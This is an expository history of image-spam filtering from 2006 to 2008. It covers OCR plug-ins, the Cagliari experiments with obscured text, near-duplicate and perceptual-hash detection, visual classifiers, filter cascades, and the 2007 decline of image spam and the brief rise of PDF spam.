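Early OCR filters had trouble with animated images. On 4 September 2006 a developer of SpamBayes, another open-source filter, wrote in *Latest CVS update, Ocrad for Windows* that its OCR did not yet handle them. The same day, Graham-Cumming published the example with the flashing word "BUY" in a blog post, *Subliminal advertising in spam?* (2006). Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, commented that such tricks had evolved "in lockstep" with an OCR plug-in for the program. He thought a single spammer was responding to the new filter. Holler said the developers tried to keep the plug-in's internals secret, although anyone could download the program, and he did not expect the secrecy to work forever.

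De Boer's plug-in already laid all the frames of a GIF on top of one another before reading them. This works for an advertisement split into transparent strips, but it fails if the spammer adds a solid frame at the end, because that frame covers everything beneath it. The file that divided the text's pixels between two frames ended with a solid, blank frame.

The FuzzyOCR developers solved this by using the timing information in the file. Debian's *Deanimate.pm*, the part of the plug-in that handles animation, works in three steps:

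1. It lists how long each frame stays on screen.
2. It chooses the frame with the longest time. If no frame lasts 15 seconds and the animation does not repeat, it chooses the last frame, because that one stays on screen when the animation ends.
3. It rebuilds the picture as the recipient would see it at that moment, including whatever shows through from earlier frames, and passes the result to the OCR program.

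In the file with the divided pixels, the plug-in chooses the second frame, which has the longest listed display time. It fills that frame's transparent pixels from the first frame and ignores the blank frame that follows. The spammer could not easily avoid this, because the advertisement had to stay on screen long enough for the recipient to read it.

### Classifying the extracted text

In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (2006), Fumera, Pillai and Roli proposed treating the text in a picture like the text in the body of an email. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which learns from examples where to draw the boundary between two categories. They trained it only on ordinary email text, to keep OCR errors out of its vocabulary, and used a commercial OCR program, ABBYY FineReader, to read the pictures in the test messages.

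The researchers used about 21,000 spam messages they had received themselves, 4% of which had pictures with text, and another 143,000 from the public SpamArchive, about 10% of which had pictures. The legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron, whose employees' emails had become public. In each run, the researchers trained the classifier on older messages and tested it on newer ones, just as a real filter has to classify mail that arrives after its training.

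The table gives the share of image spam that the classifier missed with a 20,000-word vocabulary and a false positive limit of 1%.

| Text that the classifier used | Researchers' own spam | SpamArchive |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and body only | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| Subject, body and picture | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Picture only | 19.0% | 22.9% |

Reading the pictures helped in both collections, and in some settings it cut the number of missed messages by about half. In the researchers' own mail, averaged over several vocabulary sizes at the same 1% limit, adding the picture's text helped the classifier catch an additional 19.5% of the image spam but made it miss 3.9% that it had caught from the body alone.

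Perfect OCR would hardly have improved the results. When the researchers typed out the text of the pictures and added it to the subject and body, the classifier missed 24.6% of the spam, compared with 25.3% when they used the OCR program's text. In some tests the typed text did slightly worse. The OCR program had failed to read certain financial terms that were also common in Enron's legitimate mail, and restoring them made the spam look more like that mail.

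But the text in these pictures was easy to read. Fumera and colleagues wrote that spammers were not yet obscuring text in images and that this was "not of immediate concern", although Graham-Cumming had recorded lines and specks across the text in January 2006, before they submitted their paper. They had changed their assessment by early 2007. *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, by Roli, Fumera and Pillai, shows a picture they received that January which resembled a CAPTCHA. They also warned that better OCR might help spammers break real CAPTCHAs.

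The experiment could not measure how many legitimate pictures the method would block, because none of the Enron emails contained a picture. Fumera and colleagues thought that legitimate mail with its whole message in a picture would be much rarer than spam, but one of Edge's readers did occasionally receive such mail, in the form of scanned newspaper articles.

### Testing SpamAssassin with obscured text

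The same Cagliari group then measured how much obscured text weakened a complete filter. Biggio and colleagues took 1,779 spam emails with pictures, received between July 2006 and February 2007, and replaced each picture with one of their own. This let them control how hard the text in the pictures was to read while leaving the rest of each email unchanged.

They began with a clean picture full of words from the OCR plug-in's list, in a font that gocr read easily. They then obscured it in three ways that they had seen in real spam:

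- **Random colours:** every pixel of the text had a random shade, on a background of short, randomly coloured lines.
- **Misaligned letters:** each letter moved up or down by a random amount, over a background of random coloured shapes.
- **Cut strokes:** horizontal lines in the background colour broke up the letters.

Each method had ten strengths, from 10% to 100%. To set the scale, the researchers changed each setting and measured how many words in an 80-word text the OCR programs misread. They adjusted only the settings that affected this error rate and chose the maximum so that people could still read the picture. A strength of 60% meant a setting 60% of the way between the lowest and highest settings, on a logarithmic scale for cut strokes. They made a different random version of every email at each strength, for a total of 53,370 obscured pictures.

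The OCR plug-in detected every clean picture. With random colours, its detection rate fell rapidly even at low strengths and reached zero at full strength. Cut strokes had little effect until the strength passed 80%, when detection fell sharply, also to zero. With misaligned letters, the plug-in still caught about 66% of the pictures at full strength.

The whole filter did much better. When the text in the images was obscured at full strength, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the spam, depending on the obscuring method, by using both the naive Bayes classifier and network checks such as blocklists and shared signatures. At that strength, the OCR plug-in contributed nothing against random colours and cut strokes, so SpamAssassin was catching those messages by their headers, their ordinary text, the machines that had sent them or their resemblance to reported spam.

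The researchers repeated the test with the original pictures, adding 253 emails that had more than one. These are the shares that SpamAssassin caught in each configuration:

| Configuration | Without OCR | With OCR | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither naive Bayes nor network checks | 31.6% | 41.3% | 9.7 |
| Network checks only | 46.2% | 51.4% | 5.2 |
| Naive Bayes only | 70.3% | 78.4% | 8.1 |
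| Both | 80.8% | 86.8% | 6.0 |

In the best configuration, the OCR plug-in recognised 25.3% of the emails as spam, but other rules had already caught about three quarters of those, so only 6% of all the emails were caught because of OCR. That still reduced the share of missed spam from 19.2% to 13.2%, a drop of nearly a third, which a user would notice.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that SpamAssassin was fairly robust against image spam and that OCR modules were useful only where spammers were unlikely to obscure the text. The second conclusion is less well supported than the first, because they had chosen the simplest plug-in to isolate the effect of obscured text. It used gocr and the default keywords, and did not clean the pictures or allow for misspellings. FuzzyOCR might have read more of the pictures, and the researchers acknowledged that a better OCR program could have improved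 the results but would have required more computation.

The mail also came from the researchers' own mailboxes, and other people may have received different spam campaigns. The researchers reported no false positive rate, so the experiment does not show how much legitimate mail would be lost along with the extra spam caught. Because they put the artificial pictures into old emails, the blocklists might have included more, or fewer, of the senders than when the mail first arrived.

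It is also unclear which of the other checks mattered most. In the test with artificial pictures, the researchers found that network checks alone clearly outperformed naive Bayes alone. With the original pictures, naive Bayes did better, even though the emails were mostly the same.

### Was OCR worth the computing time?

Mail administrators disagreed about using OCR to filter image spam. On 25 October, Peter Bowyer (2006) told users of the mail server Exim that FuzzyOCR was catching 100% of the current wave, with no false positives reported so far. He was "very impressed" but found that OCR needed a lot of processing, and he was considering a version that would let him choose which attachments to scan. Another administrator offered $100 for something that worked. Allard (2006), in *Exim based FuzzyOCR*, replied that OCR was the wrong approach because spammers would defeat it with unfamiliar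 fonts, new backgrounds and different letter positions.

Bowyer was describing one wave of spam, and Allard was predicting the next. The Cagliari results support Allard on simple OCR, since the plug-in recognised only a quarter of the real image spam. But many spammers lagged behind the most inventive ones, as Graham-Cumming pointed out in a Network World interview that Stewart (2006) copied to a mailing list in *Spammer using Graphical Steganography*. A large group of them used out-of-date software, he said, so a technique that had worked a few months earlier was still worth using. He thought OCR was not widely used mainly because it took so much processor time.

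Douglas Schweitzer wrote in BizTech's *Image Spam* (2007) that OCR could slow a mail system by several seconds per message. At three seconds a picture, one processor can read 28,800 pictures a day, so a provider that receives a million image spams a day would need 35 processors. The spammer pays almost nothing to send another copy. Goodman, in *my pet theory on spam and language got proven today*, feared that OCR would threaten the affordability of ordinary email and turn spam into a credible denial-of-service attack, which gives a server more work than it can handle.

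FuzzyOCR's developers reduced the work of scanning in several ways. The plug-in could store the results for pictures it had already scanned, which Holler said saved it from rereading up to 40% of image spam. By default, the Debian version stops an OCR program after ten seconds and skips pictures more than 800 pixels high or wide. It also runs late in the sequence of tests and skips messages that already have more than 10 points or fewer than −5.

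Both Cagliari papers recommended a cascade, in which fast tests run first and OCR runs only on messages those tests cannot classify. In the 2007 figures, other rules caught 80.8% of the real image spam, so a cascade could have reached the same total of 86.8% by running OCR on only the remaining 19.2%. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the filter would also have to run OCR on pictures in legitimate mail that the fast tests had not cleared.

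The best reason to read pictures despite this drawback was phishing, in which a criminal imitates a bank or another trusted organisation to steal passwords and account numbers. A message that claims to come from a bank has to look professional, so it can't use the crooked letters and speckled background that a stock tip can. Fumera and colleagues made this argument in 2006, and Biggio and colleagues repeated it a year later, though neither group reported separate results for phishing. A phishing filter would need a different word list from de Boer's, which was mainly about money and shares. Words such as "account" and "password" are more likely to appear in a phishing picture, but they also appear in genuine messages from banks.

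## Filters that recognised pictures without reading them, 2006 to 2008

Spammers could evade a filter that used exact hashes by changing a single pixel. The 1,071 pictures in Wang's collection came from only 178 batches, but no two had the same hash, so a filter that stored the hash of one picture from each batch would have caught none of the others.

People can see at a glance that such pictures belong together, without reading the text. From 2006, researchers and security companies wrote filters that didn't read the text either. Some compared new pictures with known spam. Others looked for general differences between spam pictures and photographs, or for signs that somebody had tried to make the text hard for machines to read.

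### Measuring the distance between two pictures

Near-duplicate detection flags a picture because its measured features lie close to those of a known spam picture. One of the simplest features is a colour histogram, which lists the share of the picture's pixels that have each colour. To compare two histograms X and Y, each with D colours, a program can add up the differences:

d(X, Y) = |X₁ − Y₁| + |X₂ − Y₂| + … + |X_D − Y_D|

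Mathematicians call this the L1 distance. It is 0 for two pictures with the same mix of colours and 2 for two pictures with no colour in common.

Suppose a known spam picture measures 400 by 300 pixels and has a white background, black text and a red heading. The table compares it with four other pictures.

| Picture | White | Black | Red | Blue | Distance from the known spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
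| Known spam | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| Copy with the text moved | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| Copy with 600 blue specks on the background | 89.5% | 8% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| Scanned letter | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Holiday photograph | 10% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 1.66 |

The specks change 600 pixels and give the file a completely different exact hash, but they add only 0.005 to the distance for white and 0.005 for blue. A filter that flagged any image at a distance below 0.04 would catch both copies and let the letter and the photograph through.

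The example also shows two weaknesses. A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so an innocent scan can have nearly the same histogram as an advertisement with the same colours. And if the spammer changes the background from white to yellow, 90% of the pixels change colour and the distance jumps to 1.8. Real filters reduce the second problem by grouping similar shades, so that an off-white background still counts as white.

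### Three filters and a vote

In August 2007 Wang and four colleagues presented a system that measured each picture in three ways:

- **Colour histogram:** the program sorts the pixels into 64 groups, using four levels each of red, green and blue.
- **Haar wavelet:** the program converts the picture to shades of grey and keeps 16 numbers that describe its broad pattern of light and dark, much like a very blurred thumbnail.
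- **Orientation histogram:** the program finds the edges in the picture and counts how many run in each direction, in steps of 10 degrees.

Each measurement is insensitive to different changes. Specks disappear in the blurred thumbnail. Moving the text alters the thumbnail but leaves the edges running in the same directions. In one small group of pictures, the spammer had varied the wording, text position and font colour. The colour filter caught none of these copies, but the orientation filter caught 80%.

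The system also needs a threshold for how close two pictures must be to count as a match. If the threshold is too low, the filter misses copies, and if it is too high, the filter flags innocent pictures. Wang based the threshold on legitimate pictures rather than spam, because legitimate pictures look much the same from year to year while spammers keep changing their designs. The system held 100,000 legitimate pictures from two photo-sharing sites and a stock collection. For each newly identified spam picture, it measured the distance to every legitimate picture and used the smallest distance as the threshold for that spam picture. In the example above, if the scanned letter were the nearest legitimate picture, the threshold would be 0.04.

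Each known spam picture therefore gets its own threshold, which is strict if the advertisement resembles a photograph and loose if it looks like nothing in the legitimate collection.

The researchers tested the system by marking one picture in a batch as known spam and checking whether the filters found the rest. They also ran the filters on 10 million pictures from the photo site Flickr to count false positives.

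| Who decides | Spam detected | False positive rate | Flickr pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram alone | 84.7% | 0.08655% | 8,655 |
| Haar wavelet alone | 82.3% | 0.02393% | 2,393 |
| Orientation histogram alone | 81.6% | 0.06360% | 6,360 |
| Any one of the three | 96.1% | 0.17336% | 17,336 |
| A vote (at least two of the three) | 88.9% | 0.00072% | 72 |
| All three together | 63.6% | 0% | 0 |

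The vote detected more spam and flagged far fewer innocent pictures than any single filter, because the filters made different mistakes. Of the 17,336 Flickr pictures that at least one filter flagged, only 72 were close enough to known spam by two measurements. Copies of one template usually resemble each other in several ways, whereas a photograph that happens to have the same colours as an advertisement rarely has the same pattern of light and dark too.

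Whether the vote is the best rule depends on how harmful a false positive is. Suppose a server receives 1,000 spam pictures and 1,000 legitimate ones. If any single filter can mark a picture as spam, the server catches 72 more spam pictures than it would with a vote, but loses about 1.7 more legitimate ones. This looser rule is better only if losing a legitimate picture is less than about 42 times as harmful as missing a spam picture. On the λ scale from the research on text filters, the looser rule is better at λ = 9 and the vote is much better at λ = 999.

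Among the large groups, the system did worst on the 240 pictures in which spammers had varied the position of the text, the colour of the lines, and the colour and type of the font. The vote caught 63.7% of these. The colour filter alone caught only 42.8%, as expected when spammers change the colours. Even with this combination of changes, the system caught most of the copies once it had one of them.

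### What the test left out

The false positive rate depends on how many spam pictures the system has stored. If a new photograph comes from the same source as the 100,000 stored ones, there is a 1 in 100,001 chance that it lies closer to a given spam picture than any of them do. Each stored spam picture therefore adds about 0.001% to a filter's expected false positive rate, minus any overlap. For 178 batches, the expected rate is at most 0.18% per filter, and the measured rates were between 0.02% and 0.09%.

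In Wang's results, the false positive rates for each kind of spam add up exactly to the overall rate, so more templates should mean more mistakes. The seven email accounts received 178 batches of spam in three months. At that pace, a year's templates would raise the rate to about 0.7% if one filter is enough to mark an image as spam, and to about 0.003% if the filters vote. A large email provider would see more templates than seven accounts. Wang suggested deleting entries that had not caught any spam recently, which would limit the growth.

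A more serious gap is that the legitimate pictures were photographs, not attachments from real email. Wang thought they were a good sample of the pictures people send, but people and companies also send scanned letters, screenshots, logos and charts, which have plain backgrounds and sharp edges like image spam. The false positive rate in an office could be much higher than 72 in 10 million, but we can't tell from the experiment how much higher.

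The system also could not catch the first copy of a new template. Something else had to identify it, such as a spam trap, a suspicious header or a report from a user. The researchers gave the filters one known copy from each batch and left out batches with only one picture, so the 88.9% applies only after that first identification. Because spammers had to send their pictures in bulk, a provider with millions of users could expect to identify a campaign early, but a company with a few dozen mailboxes could not unless it received fingerprints from elsewhere.

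One spam picture needed 116 measurements (64 + 16 + 36) and three thresholds. At four bytes each, these took up 476 bytes, which was small enough to share. Wang proposed that mail servers send them to a central server, which would distribute them to everyone else, much as Razor and Pyzor shared fingerprints of text.

The filters were also fast. On a 3 GHz Pentium 4, running all three on a new picture took less than 50 milliseconds, excluding the time to decompress the image file, even with 10,000 known spam pictures to compare it with. At that speed, one processor could check at least 1.7 million pictures a day, compared with 28,800 for OCR at three seconds a picture.

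### Company filters and shorter fingerprints

The security company BitDefender was already using a histogram method in 2006. *The medium or the message?* (Cosoi, 2006) describes the company's measure, called Spam Image Distance. It treats two colours as matching if they are nearly the same and cover a similar number of pixels in both pictures. This makes it harder to evade the filter with small changes of shade. Before comparing pictures, the filter removes random specks. If a picture is split into slices that HTML reassembles on the screen, the filter also joins the slices' histograms.

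Cosoi reported a detection rate of 98.7% on several million images from real spam. Another 1.23% of the files were too badly damaged for the filter to extract a histogram. These are a vendor's own figures, and the "false positive" figure of 0.03% is hard to interpret because a collection of spam contains no legitimate pictures to flag. Cosoi's estimate that a genuinely new image appeared about once a day may be more useful. If the estimate is right, a few analysts could have kept up with the templates, though not with the copies.

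Spammers had also found a way to make such a filter block real mail. They pasted company logos into their pictures as noise, and if the filter learned to treat a logo as part of the spam, it could later block mail from that company. The filter's operators therefore could not simply add everything that looked like spam to the database.

Comparing a new picture with every stored one becomes slow as the database grows. A fuzzy hash helps because it reduces the picture to a short fingerprint that stays similar when the content changes slightly. For pictures it is also called a perceptual hash. A patent, Yahoo's *Filter for blocking image-based spam*, describes one with 125 bits, which fit into 16 bytes. The program makes it in four steps:

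1. It shrinks the picture to a standard size, such as 128 by 128 pixels.
2. It filters the picture to bring out the shape of the text and remove noise.
3. It describes the result as a mixture of patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps the broadest. Each pattern becomes a 1 if it is stronger than a reference level and a 0 if it is not.
4. It takes 119 of these bits and adds 6 bits that describe the picture's brightness.

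Moving a few specks hardly affects the broad patterns, so most of the 125 bits stay the same. The same change would flip about half the bits of an exact hash.

The program then has to find similar fingerprints without searching the whole database. Yahoo's design uses min-hash, which a simplified scheme can illustrate. Suppose the program makes five keys from each fingerprint, each consisting of ten bits from fixed, randomly chosen positions. Two fingerprints that agree on 120 of their 125 bits have about a 65% chance of sharing any given key and a more than 99% chance of sharing at least one of the five. Unrelated fingerprints agree on about half their bits, so they have only about a 0.5% chance of sharing at least one key. The program can therefore look up the five keys in a table and skip almost all unrelated fingerprints.

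Yahoo's method also gives the bits different weights. A perceptron, a simple program that learns from examples, works out which bits are most useful for recognising known spam. If trusted users report that the filter has blocked a legitimate picture, the operator can exempt it. Yahoo's patent does not show how well the design works or whether the company used it, but it does show how far image filtering had moved from reading words.

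### Classifiers for templates nobody had seen

A different kind of filter is designed to recognise spam pictures in general, so it can catch a new template the first time it appears. Researchers collect examples of spam and legitimate pictures, choose features that a program can measure, and use a learning algorithm that learns from those features to tell the two groups apart. Naive Bayes filters had used the same method with words.

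In *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam* (2007), Mark Dredze, Reuven Gevaryahu and Ari Elias-Bachrach concentrated on speed, starting with the features that a program can extract most quickly. Many of these come from file metadata, the information stored alongside the pixels. A program can read the format, dimensions and file size from the first few bytes or from the mail itself, without decompressing the picture, whereas finding edges requires calculations at every pixel. *Detecting Image Spam using Visual Features and Near Duplicate Detection* (Mehta, Nangia and colleagues, 2008) lists the features that Dredze and his colleagues considered. Of the 7,674 features, 7,195 were image metadata and 332 concerned the file format. Only 123 described colours, edges or individual pixels.

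A picture's file properties can help identify spam because spammers made millions of pictures with a few programs. If one of those programs always writes the same unusual setting into the file, that setting identifies its output better than any word in the advertisement. But the spammer can change the setting without putting off customers, as crooked letters do, because nobody who reads an advertisement for shares looks at the file's metadata. Mehta and colleagues objected in 2008 that spammers could easily modify these features. A filter that relies on them has to learn new ones whenever spammers change their software.

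To test this classifier, Dredze and his colleagues collected legitimate pictures from their own email, while most researchers used photographs from the web. This was an advantage, because a classifier that has seen only photographs as legitimate mail may just learn to separate photographs from text.

This problem affects *Image Spam Hunter*, in which Gao, Yang and colleagues trained a filter on 928 spam pictures and 830 photographs from Flickr. They reasoned that a picture drawn by a computer has a few dominant colours, while a photograph contains many shades that blend into one another. Their program records how common each colour is, from most to least, but not which colour it is, so a spammer gains nothing by turning a white background yellow. It also measures the directions of edges, as Wang's did. The system flags a picture only if two classifiers, one for colour and one for edges, both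 classify it as spam.

Gao and colleagues reported that the system detected 89.44% of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.86% of the photographs. That false positive rate comes from about seven wrongly flagged pictures, so it is only a rough estimate. The system took up to 0.4 seconds per picture, which allows about 216,000 pictures a day. Its typical mistakes were flagging scanned documents that contained icons and missing spam that was mostly a photograph. The researchers thought correcting these mistakes would require reading the text.

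Gao and colleagues' spam collection had another problem, which affects any classifier trained on users' reports. A large campaign can fill the collection with copies of one picture, and the classifier then learns to recognise that campaign instead of spam in general. To avoid this, they grouped similar pictures and took equal numbers from each of the largest groups. They left out the small groups, partly because people disagree about what counts as spam. For example, an advertisement for fur may disgust one recipient and interest another.

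Mehta and colleagues used many more visual features, including the shapes in the picture and the coarseness of its texture. They shrank each picture to 100 by 100 pixels, which removed much of the random noise and saved time. On the public SpamArchive collection, their classifier reached an accuracy of almost 98%, about six percentage points better than earlier results on the same spam. Its accuracy was still more than 95% when it was trained on only a tenth of the pictures.

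Those percentages also don't show how often the classifier mistook legitimate pictures for spam. The researchers had about two spam pictures for every legitimate one, so an accuracy of 98% could mean a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 6%, depending on which pictures the classifier got wrong. Almost 3,000 of the 13,621 files in the SpamArchive collection could not be opened as images, which the researchers attributed to deliberate manipulation by spammers. The test therefore left out about a fifth of the files in the collection.

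The same researchers also tried near-duplicate detection. Their program represented each picture as four overlapping patches of colour and texture, then grouped pictures whose patches were similar. It sorted 1,004 of Wang's pictures into 140 groups and put 24% of the pictures in the wrong group. When the researchers set the number of groups to 178, the error rate fell below 16%. Some of the errors were harmless, because the original batches were very narrow and the program had merged pictures that looked alike.

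Mehta and colleagues expected near-duplicate detection to be "clueless about images previously unseen", and it gave weak results in early experiments on mixed collections. They recommended it for mail servers that share spam reports, where one user's report can protect the others. A visual classifier could handle new templates, and near-duplicate detection could then catch the copies with fewer false positives.

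It is hard to say which classifier was best, because each group used its own legitimate pictures, and these had a large effect on the results. A filter that does well with beach photographs may do badly with scanned invoices. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) compared several methods on the same public collections, but image spam had long passed its peak by then.

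### Treating obfuscation as evidence of spam

Roli and colleagues at the University of Cagliari proposed looking for the noise that had defeated OCR instead of trying to read the message. Hardly anyone sends a friend a picture of text with lines cut through the letters, so the damage is itself suspicious. The researchers compared this to how a person may notice an intruder because of his camouflage.

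Detecting damage to the text in an image is easier than reading the text. The hardest part of solving a CAPTCHA was finding where each letter began and ended, but a filter that looks for damage only has to establish that the letters are hard to separate. This approach also doesn't help spammers break CAPTCHAs, whereas better OCR might.

*Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* and *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information* (both Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2007) measured the damage to the text after reducing the picture to black and white, the same first step that an OCR program takes. They looked for characters that had broken into pieces or merged with their neighbours, and for noise that interfered with the characters, such as specks touching the letters.

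As a simplified example, a program can detect such defects by counting the black shapes in an image and comparing their sizes, without identifying any letters. A clean line of 40 letters produces about 40 separate shapes, most of them of similar height. If the spammer draws lines through the text in the background colour, the same letters may break into 100 small pieces. Lines in the text colour may join the letters into ten wide shapes, and specks add many tiny ones.

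Because the measurements come from the black-and-white picture, they mainly reflect damage that affects OCR. Faint specks that vanish in the conversion aren't measured, but they don't stop an OCR program from reading the text either.

An OCR filter can read clean text, as the simple plug-in did with every clean picture in the SpamAssassin test, but damaging the letters enough to stop the OCR program reveals the picture as spam. Random colours and cut strokes, the two methods that completely defeated the plug-in in that test, can both leave letters in pieces. A few cut strokes were not enough to defeat it.

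Some changes, however, make letters hard to recognise without breaking or joining them. Wavy, rotated or handwritten-looking text may still keep every letter whole. Moving letters up and down also leaves them intact, although this was the least effective method against the OCR plug-in. A spammer who knew about the obfuscation filter could have favoured these tricks.

Legitimate pictures, such as faxes, poor scans and logos on patterned backgrounds, can also contain broken letters and specks. Gargiulo and Sansone had noticed the same problem with the junk in OCR output. It would therefore be safer to add a few points to a message's spam score for damaged text than to block the message outright.

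The evidence published in 2007 was limited. The researchers described their tests as preliminary and ran them only on spam pictures from their own mail, so the tests could not show how often a filter would flag legitimate pictures. Fumera, Roli and colleagues (2008) later gave the obfuscation measurements to a classifier as features and tested it on pictures from real spam and legitimate email. The classifier did better with these features than with general ones such as colour, which supports using obfuscation as one piece of evidence among several.

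The reasoning behind these filters has outlasted them. Hossary and Tomasin (2025) summarise it in *VBSF*, in their review of earlier work: if somebody has deliberately obscured the text in a picture to defeat OCR, the picture is likely to be spam. A program can detect only the damage to the text, so it has to infer whether the damage was deliberate.

### Putting the cheap tests first

Near-duplicate detection needed a known copy of the image, fast classifiers relied on features that spammers could change, and OCR was slow, so no single method was enough. Biggio and colleagues recommended a cascade in which tests for obscured text could run before OCR. A provider could add other fast tests in the same way.

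Suppose a provider receives a million pictures a day. If OCR takes three seconds per picture, reading them all would occupy 35 processors. In a cascade, a classifier that takes 5 milliseconds per picture first examines them all, which takes about 83 minutes on a single processor. If it classifies 90% of them with high confidence, the other 100,000 go on to near-duplicate detection, which takes another 83 minutes at 50 milliseconds each. If that settles half of those, OCR has to read only 50,000 pictures, which takes about 42 hours of processor time, so two processors can handle all three stages.

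Dredze and his colleagues applied the same principle inside one classifier. Their program computed a feature only when it was needed for a decision, so an obvious case might require only the file's format and size. Wang's system was also part of a cascade, in which the ordinary spam filter examined each message first and supplied the image filters with known spam.

The saving depends on trusting the early tests. If a fast classifier can approve a picture, a spammer may be able to copy the metadata of an ordinary camera photograph and get the advertisement delivered before any slower filter examines it. The provider can prevent this by letting the fast tests block pictures but not approve them. Every legitimate picture then has to go through OCR. If 200,000 of the million pictures are legitimate, reading them takes about seven processors, which is more than the two in the example above but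 far fewer than 35.

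## Why image spam collapsed in 2007 and 2008

In January 2007 about half of all spam was image spam. By July the share had fallen below a tenth, although people were receiving as much spam as before. Filter makers took credit for the fall, and so did the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had acted against stock fraud in March.

### The fall in figures

Symantec published the most complete series of image spam figures. The June 2007 issue of its monthly report, *The State of Spam*, covers January to May, and the July issue adds June. The later figures come from SC Media's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* (2007) and Prince's *Spam and the Housing Bust* (2007).

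| 2007 | Image spam, share of all spam | PDF spam, share of all spam | All spam, share of email |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52% (peak) | – | – |
| March | 37% | – | about 65% |
| April | 27% | – | about 65% |
| May | 16% | – | about 65% |
| June | 14.5% | first reports | about 65% |
| July | 8% | 2% to 8% | 66% |
| August | 10% | nearly 20%, then under 1% | 69% |
| September | 7% | – | 70% |

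The July figure may be slightly too low for the whole month. ITWeb's *Spammers are changing tack* (2007) quotes Symantec as saying that image spam reached its low of 8% in the middle of the month.

If spam was already about 65% of all email in January, image spam fell from about 34% of email that month to 5% in July, while other spam rose from 31% to 61%. Spammers therefore replaced image spam with other spam almost one for one.

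The number of images fell along with their share of spam. To send as many in September as in January, spammers would have had to increase their total output more than sevenfold. Swidler (2007), in *1 billion messages not served*, reported much slower growth at the mail-filtering company Postini, where spam volume in October 2007 was about 3.6 times that of September 2006.

Two other companies recorded a similar fall. Marshal's figure dropped from 40% in the first quarter to 15.6% in the week ending 20 May (Salek, *The end of image spam*, 2007). Commtouch's dropped from 30% in the first quarter to under 5% in the third (Silicon Republic, *Spam hits all-time high during Q3 2007*, 2007).

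In Computerworld's *PDF spam ready to take replace declining image spam*, Secure Computing vice president Paul Henry gives a much higher figure than Symantec's June average of 14.5%. He puts image spam at about 38% at the beginning of July and about half that soon afterwards.

The companies may have counted at different points. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2007) explains that the company counted messages at its business customers' mail servers, after network blocklists had turned some senders away. Suppose 1,000 spam messages arrive, 400 of them with pictures. If the blocklists stop 80% of the messages with pictures, because those come from well-known botnets, and 40% of the other messages, then 80 with pictures and 360 without remain. A company would report 40% image spam if it counted before the blocklists and 18% if it counted after them. The Computerworld article doesn't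 describe Secure Computing's method, so this is only a possible explanation.

Filtering companies also defined image spam differently. MessageLabs included PDF files, which made up about a fifth of the image spam it counted in July, according to SPAMfighter (2007). Symantec counted PDFs separately and defined image spam as mail with the picture inside the message, so it no longer counted a spammer's messages as image spam if the spammer moved the same picture to a website.

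### From pictures to links, documents and sound

Some spammers linked to pictures instead of attaching them. Masters of Media's *Smart spam and stupid spam and stock spam spam spam spam* (2007) describes a stock tip that arrived on 4 April as an attached picture, surrounded by scrambled text. Soon afterwards, the blogger received a few lines of text about the stock UFSJ, with a link to a picture on a file-sharing site. In May, Symantec reported that spammers were using legitimate picture-hosting services for stock tips, and in June it reported more spam with links to pictures.

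Spammers had used this method in 2003, but now the links led to legitimate sites. Blocking a whole hosting service would also block other people's photographs.

PDF spam appeared in June. One version looked like a professional stock newsletter, with none of the specks and crooked letters of image spam. It promoted a German company, and IronPort told Computerworld that spammers sent it more than 5 billion times in its first few days. The other was an ordinary stock-spam picture inside a PDF file. Symantec estimated that spammers sent it to more than 30 million people between 17 and 27 June.

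Spammers then repeated with PDFs, in weeks, the changes that had taken them years with pictures. On 3 July Van Horenbeeck (2007), in *New mutation of PDF spam*, reported that the pages now varied in size, some 4 by 3 inches and others 6 by 1, and that spammers had obscured the text, which made it harder for OCR programs to read. On 22 July Liston (2007), in *Recent change in Stock-Spam Tactics (PDF and excel)*, noted that spammers had replaced the text in their PDFs with pictures, presumably because filters could extract the text. Johnston (2007), in the MessageLabs paper *PDF Spam*, listed randomised, corrupted and variable-length files. Other PDFs used document protection settings or included random words to mislead statistical filters.

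The biggest wave came in early August, when spammers sent a PDF promoting shares in Prime Time Group. Total spam in Sophos's traps rose 30% in 24 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious spam on the rise, PDF spam RIP* (2007). In Symantec's figures, PDF spam reached nearly 20% of all spam that month. Image spam made up about another 10%, so for a short time spammers hid their message in an attached picture or PDF in almost 30% of all spam, about the same share as in April. By the end of August, PDF spam had fallen below 1%. Commtouch, however, found a steady 3% to 5% during the third quarter.

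Sophos thought PDF spam failed because people had to open it. An advertisement in the body of an email appears in the preview pane, but a PDF shows only an icon until the recipient clicks it. Liston had expected the same problem, but when he checked a few stocks touted in PDF spam he had received, their prices seemed to have moved just as much as after text and image spam. His sample was small, and he made the comparison before the August wave.

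Spammers also tried Excel spreadsheets, compressed files, password-protected files and an audio file that recommended a stock. None of these replaced image spam for long. *Spammers Go Old School as Gimmicks Fail*, an Internet News article on Symantec's figures from early 2008, puts image spam at 8% and reports that PDF and MP3 spam had never really taken off. Most spam messages were now 2 to 5 kilobytes long. Many spammers had gone back to sending a short text with a link, sometimes a Google search link that took the recipient straight to the spammer's site.

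### Did better filters drive spammers away?

Symantec thought better filters were a likely cause of the decline, and Doug Bowers, who worked on its filters, said that spammers "gave up" on pictures as filters improved. Henry agreed, while Marshal's Bradley Anstis called better filters only a possible reason. All three companies sold filters, but Jim DeSantis, a customer who designed email systems for a consulting firm, gave a similar account. He told Computerworld that filters and blocklists had reduced the spammers' earlier attempts.

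The dates are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Some filters were already using OCR and colour histograms in 2006, yet image spam kept growing until January 2007. Companies needed time to install new filters and spammers needed time to notice the effect, so a delay of several months is plausible. Monthly detection rates could settle the matter, but none of these companies published them alongside its figures for the decline.

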